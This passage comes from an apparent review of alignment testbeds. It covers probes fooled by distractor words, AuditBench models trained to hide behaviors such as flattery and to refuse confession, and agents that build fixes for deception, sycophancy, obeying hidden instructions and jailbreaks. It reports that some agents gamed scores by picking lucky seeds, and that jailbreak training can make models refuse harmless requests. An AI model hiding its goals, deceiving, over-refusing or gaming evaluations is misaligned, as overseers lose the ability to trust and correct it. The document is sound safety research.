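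Farquhar and colleagues tested this with movie reviews and Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, the unsupervised methods' accuracy at judging the review's sentiment fell to chance. Two simpler methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and k-means clustering, separated the prompts by the added word instead, as did many of the CCS probes. In a more realistic version, the prompt stated the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

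In a third test, the prompt only implied Alice's opinion, explaining that she gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes followed Alice's opinion on companies, and their random starting weights determined which ones did. PCA and k-means mostly stayed accurate. Logistic regression with labels worked well in all the experiments, so the information was there. As in many networks trained on Waterbirds, the method picked out something else.

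Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that earlier datasets made such methods look too good. These datasets often had balanced classes, only answerable questions and no feature more prominent than truth. They changed each of these conditions and tested a wider range of methods, including a probe trained on an easier, labelled task:

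- On math problems, marking one solution as a character's favorite lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 points. Extra punctuation changed it by less than 5 points for most methods, and a different verb tense by less than 2.
- On political statements, the prompt asked whether each one was factually correct. The answers of every method except some ensembles matched the statements' political leaning more closely than their correctness.
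- On computer commands, at least 99% of the training examples were safe. None of the methods that learned from them had an AUC above 0.75 at detecting malicious commands. The probe trained on the easier task reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter version.

Imbalanced training data did not always hurt performance. On the math data, CCS and PCA probes trained only on incorrect solutions did at least as well as those trained on balanced data. Those trained only on correct solutions did clearly worse.

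An unsupervised method can also fail because the intended concept isn't prominent in what the model has learned. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a task in which the better poem is always the one that mentions the sun. Its method, which searches for labels that are consistent with each other according to the model, did no better than guessing. The task was impossible by design, since the model was given no information about this preference, but people may well want models to follow standards that are similarly not prominent.

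### Auditing tools and hidden behaviors

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) introduced 56 models for testing tools that help an auditor find a model's flaw without being told what it is. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering the user or subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The team instilled every behavior in two ways, with example conversations that show it or with documents that describe it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess. The more effective one, KTO, explicitly penalizes confessions.

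An AI agent questions each model and then makes ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and the audit succeeds if any guess is right. The agent ran 16 audits per model with ordinary chat alone and 16 more with each of 12 added tools. Chat alone succeeded in 35.5% of audits, and the best tool raised this to 58.0%. In this tool, a second model writes many openings, which the audited model continues as plain text instead of as a chat.

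This tool's lead came mainly from the models trained on documents. It succeeded in 86.6% of audits of those models after the weaker training against confession and 82.6% after KTO. On models trained with conversations and KTO, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the 12 did worse than chat alone. Continuing plain text is close to what the document-trained models did in training, so the tool probably benefits from how researchers planted the flaw.

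Five of the tools read or alter the model's activations. The table shows how their average success rate differed from that of chat alone.

| How the model learned the behavior | Weaker training against confession | KTO |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | +6.7 points | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Less than 1 point | −3.8 points |

Each cell covers 14 models, so the rate for chat alone comes from 224 audits and has a standard error of up to 3.3 points. The two losses could therefore be due to chance, but there is no sign that the gain in the first cell carries over to the others. This may be partly because the team developed the tools on 12 models with the weaker training.

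Whether a tool helped also depended on the behavior. Petri, an automated auditor, holds many conversations with a model and summarizes them. With these summaries, the agent recognized models that defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 with chat alone. But it recognized models with a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 audits, compared with 60 with chat alone.

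### Ten failures in small open models

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents can invent training methods that reduce ten known failures, including deception, giving in to users' mistaken beliefs, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. The failures already occurred in open models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters, so nobody had to plant them.

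For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 proposed methods, trained the model for about half an hour at a time and received scores on three to five benchmarks. A method's score on a benchmark is the fraction it closes of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result. The overall score is the geometric mean of the benchmark scores, which penalizes uneven progress. For example, scores of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 average 0.57 but have a geometric mean of 0.40.

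The researchers withheld one further benchmark for each failure from the agents. The method with the highest overall score beat the untrained model on all ten of these held-out benchmarks. The researchers then chose among the leading methods by held-out score and tested the chosen ones on larger models and in Petri's conversations. The gains persisted on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. In the conversations, the chosen method did better than the untrained model for almost every failure and conversation length.

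This is better evidence of transfer than a typical debiasing paper offers, but the held-out benchmarks were deliberately close to the others, since each had to involve the same mechanism. For power seeking, the held-out benchmark used new games from the same collection. For deception, it covered lying under pressure but not lying on instruction, which Chen and colleagues treat as a different mechanism.

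Using several benchmarks seems to have been essential. When agents worked on hidden instructions with a single benchmark, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on it. The same method closed 2.0% of the gap on one benchmark they had not used and made the model worse on another (−11.9%). In a repeat of the test on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into harmful answers, three teams each used a different benchmark. All three improved on their own benchmark, but the average change on the others was close to zero.

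A higher benchmark score didn't always mean better behavior in conversation either. Petri rates each failure from 1 to 10, and lower scores are safer. For deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a mid-ranked method 5.4 and the top-ranked method 5.7. For hidden instructions, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. The benchmarks evidently distinguished poor methods from decent ones, but hardly decent ones from the best. Chen and colleagues caution that they audited only four methods for each of these two failures.

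### Objections carried over from the image datasets

The image datasets give several reasons to distrust good results on a testbed, including that a planted flaw may be easier to handle than a natural one. AuditBench supports this for finding flaws. Its different kinds of model had the same 14 behaviors, but average success across tools ranged from 51.3% on the easiest kind to 22.2% on the hardest. Sheshadri and colleagues add that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, interpretable part of a model, so flaws that arise more diffusely may be harder to find.

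The evidence is thinner for removing flaws. Chen and colleagues reduced natural failures, so success isn't limited to planted ones. But for each failure they chose the model with the most room to improve, which probably made large gains easier. None of these studies applies the same method to both a planted and a natural version of one flaw, so this part of the objection is untested.

Alignment researchers also commonly tune their methods with labels that won't exist in practice. Burns and colleagues checked their methods against correct labels many times during development, although they held out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks. On language tasks, stopping training at the best true accuracy recovered 15 points more of the performance gap than training to the end, and 10 points more than using the weak labels to decide when to stop. They don't count stopping by true accuracy as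 a valid method.

Even unsupervised probes use some labels. CCS finds a direction but doesn't determine which end means "true", so Farquhar and colleagues chose the end that gave the higher accuracy. This means no probe can score much below 50%. Canavan and colleagues also chose which layer to read by how well CCS did on the unmodified math data. In AuditBench, the researchers knew the hidden behavior and refined their tools by checking whether the output pointed to it. Wen and colleagues let their agents submit an unlimited number of answers for scoring, and concede that the test set had in effect become a validation set. Some agents tried many random seeds and kept the one that happened to score best.

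Weak baselines affect some of the comparisons but not others. According to Anthropic's summary of Chen and colleagues' study, the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception and human researchers closed 20%. The 28 researchers had up to eight hours per idea and couldn't test or revise anything, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Chen and colleagues say this is not a direct comparison. Comparing an ERM baseline tried with three settings to a new method tried with 50 would be unfair in the same way.

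AuditBench is better in this respect because its baseline, an agent that can only chat, is strong enough that many tools failed to beat it. In a comparison of lie detectors published by Anthropic, fine-tuned detectors sometimes barely beat prompted models, and larger prompted models often did better. But a poorly implemented method can look useless, as DFR did at first on UrbanCars. In AuditBench, three prompting tools succeeded about 35% of the time when the agent wrote the inputs itself and 52% to 58% of the time when a second model wrote them. The comparison between prompting tools and tools that read activations therefore depends partly on how much work went into each.

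A single score can hide harm elsewhere. JTT recognized more blond men but made many more errors overall, and training against jailbreaks can make a model refuse harmless requests. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that did this. On one jailbreak benchmark, the rejected methods closed 80.1% of the gap and the accepted ones 28.6%. Without this check, the agents would have had a strong incentive to make the models refuse almost everything.

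The check on general ability was looser and would miss any drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points. The share of prompts on which the model followed every formatting and wording instruction fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each drop alone could be noise, but noise probably doesn't explain a drop in all ten.

The main experiments also scored one failure at a time, so a method could have made another failure worse without anyone noticing. Two searches on larger models scored ten kinds of harm together and rejected any model that got significantly worse on at least one. In one search, 73 of 340 trained versions failed this rule or another check, and in the other, 90 of 227 did.

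### Where alignment testbeds differ

Apart from a few labeling errors, everyone can agree which Waterbirds images show a waterbird. It is much harder to establish that a language model is lying, because this depends on what the model believes. A model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest.

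In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving found that existing models trained to lie often don't verifiably believe the opposite of what they say, which makes earlier results on lie detectors, good or bad, hard to interpret. Building a testbed therefore doesn't guarantee a known ground truth, because the builders may know what they trained a model to say without knowing whether it is a lie. Cooney and colleagues built 13 models whose beliefs they could verify in the models' written reasoning.

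Alignment researchers also work with general-purpose models. A Waterbirds classifier has one task, but people use a language model for so many that a few benchmarks cover a much smaller share of what can go wrong. However, researchers can test the same trained language model on many tasks and in open-ended conversation, as Chen and colleagues did. Researchers can't use a Waterbirds classifier to learn whether the fix also helps with other animals or other kinds of cue.

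Pretraining makes results in both fields harder to interpret. ImageNet features already solve most of Waterbirds, and Burns and colleagues warn that their models had probably read material similar to the language tasks. Knowledge that no human has written down may be harder to draw out of a model. They also expect future models to be very good at predicting what people will say, including people's mistakes. GPT-4's pretraining would have done little to teach it a small model's mistakes, and larger students imitated their supervisor's errors less. Both differences probably make the results better than they would be with human supervisors and superhuman models.

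The best reason to use testbeds is that some flaws are too rare or too well hidden to study otherwise. Researchers who distrust Waterbirds can test on X-rays from another hospital, but they have no collection of deployed models with confirmed secret loyalties. If an audit of an ordinary model finds nothing, the model may be sound or the auditor may have missed a flaw. When researchers plant the flaw themselves, they can count how often auditors miss it. AI agents can also repeat the audit from scratch, which human auditors can't do once they know the answer.

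A testbed can also disprove a general claim. One experiment with "Banana" and "Shed" is enough to show that a probe can be consistent without having found knowledge. But success on 14 planted behaviors can't show that a tool will find another one, and it is even weaker evidence if researchers planted all 14 in the same way. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on models trained in many different ways, because nobody knows which kind of training best matches the difficulty of auditing future models.

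The choice of testbed matters most when a method can't be tested on its real task. Canavan and colleagues give the example of using an unsupervised method to catch AI systems breaking the law in ways that people wouldn't notice. Nobody could label the real cases to check the method, so its errors might stay hidden until they caused serious harm. Good results on balanced math problems would be weak evidence that the method would work there. A more relevant testbed would make violations rare and include a more prominent cue that points to the wrong answer.
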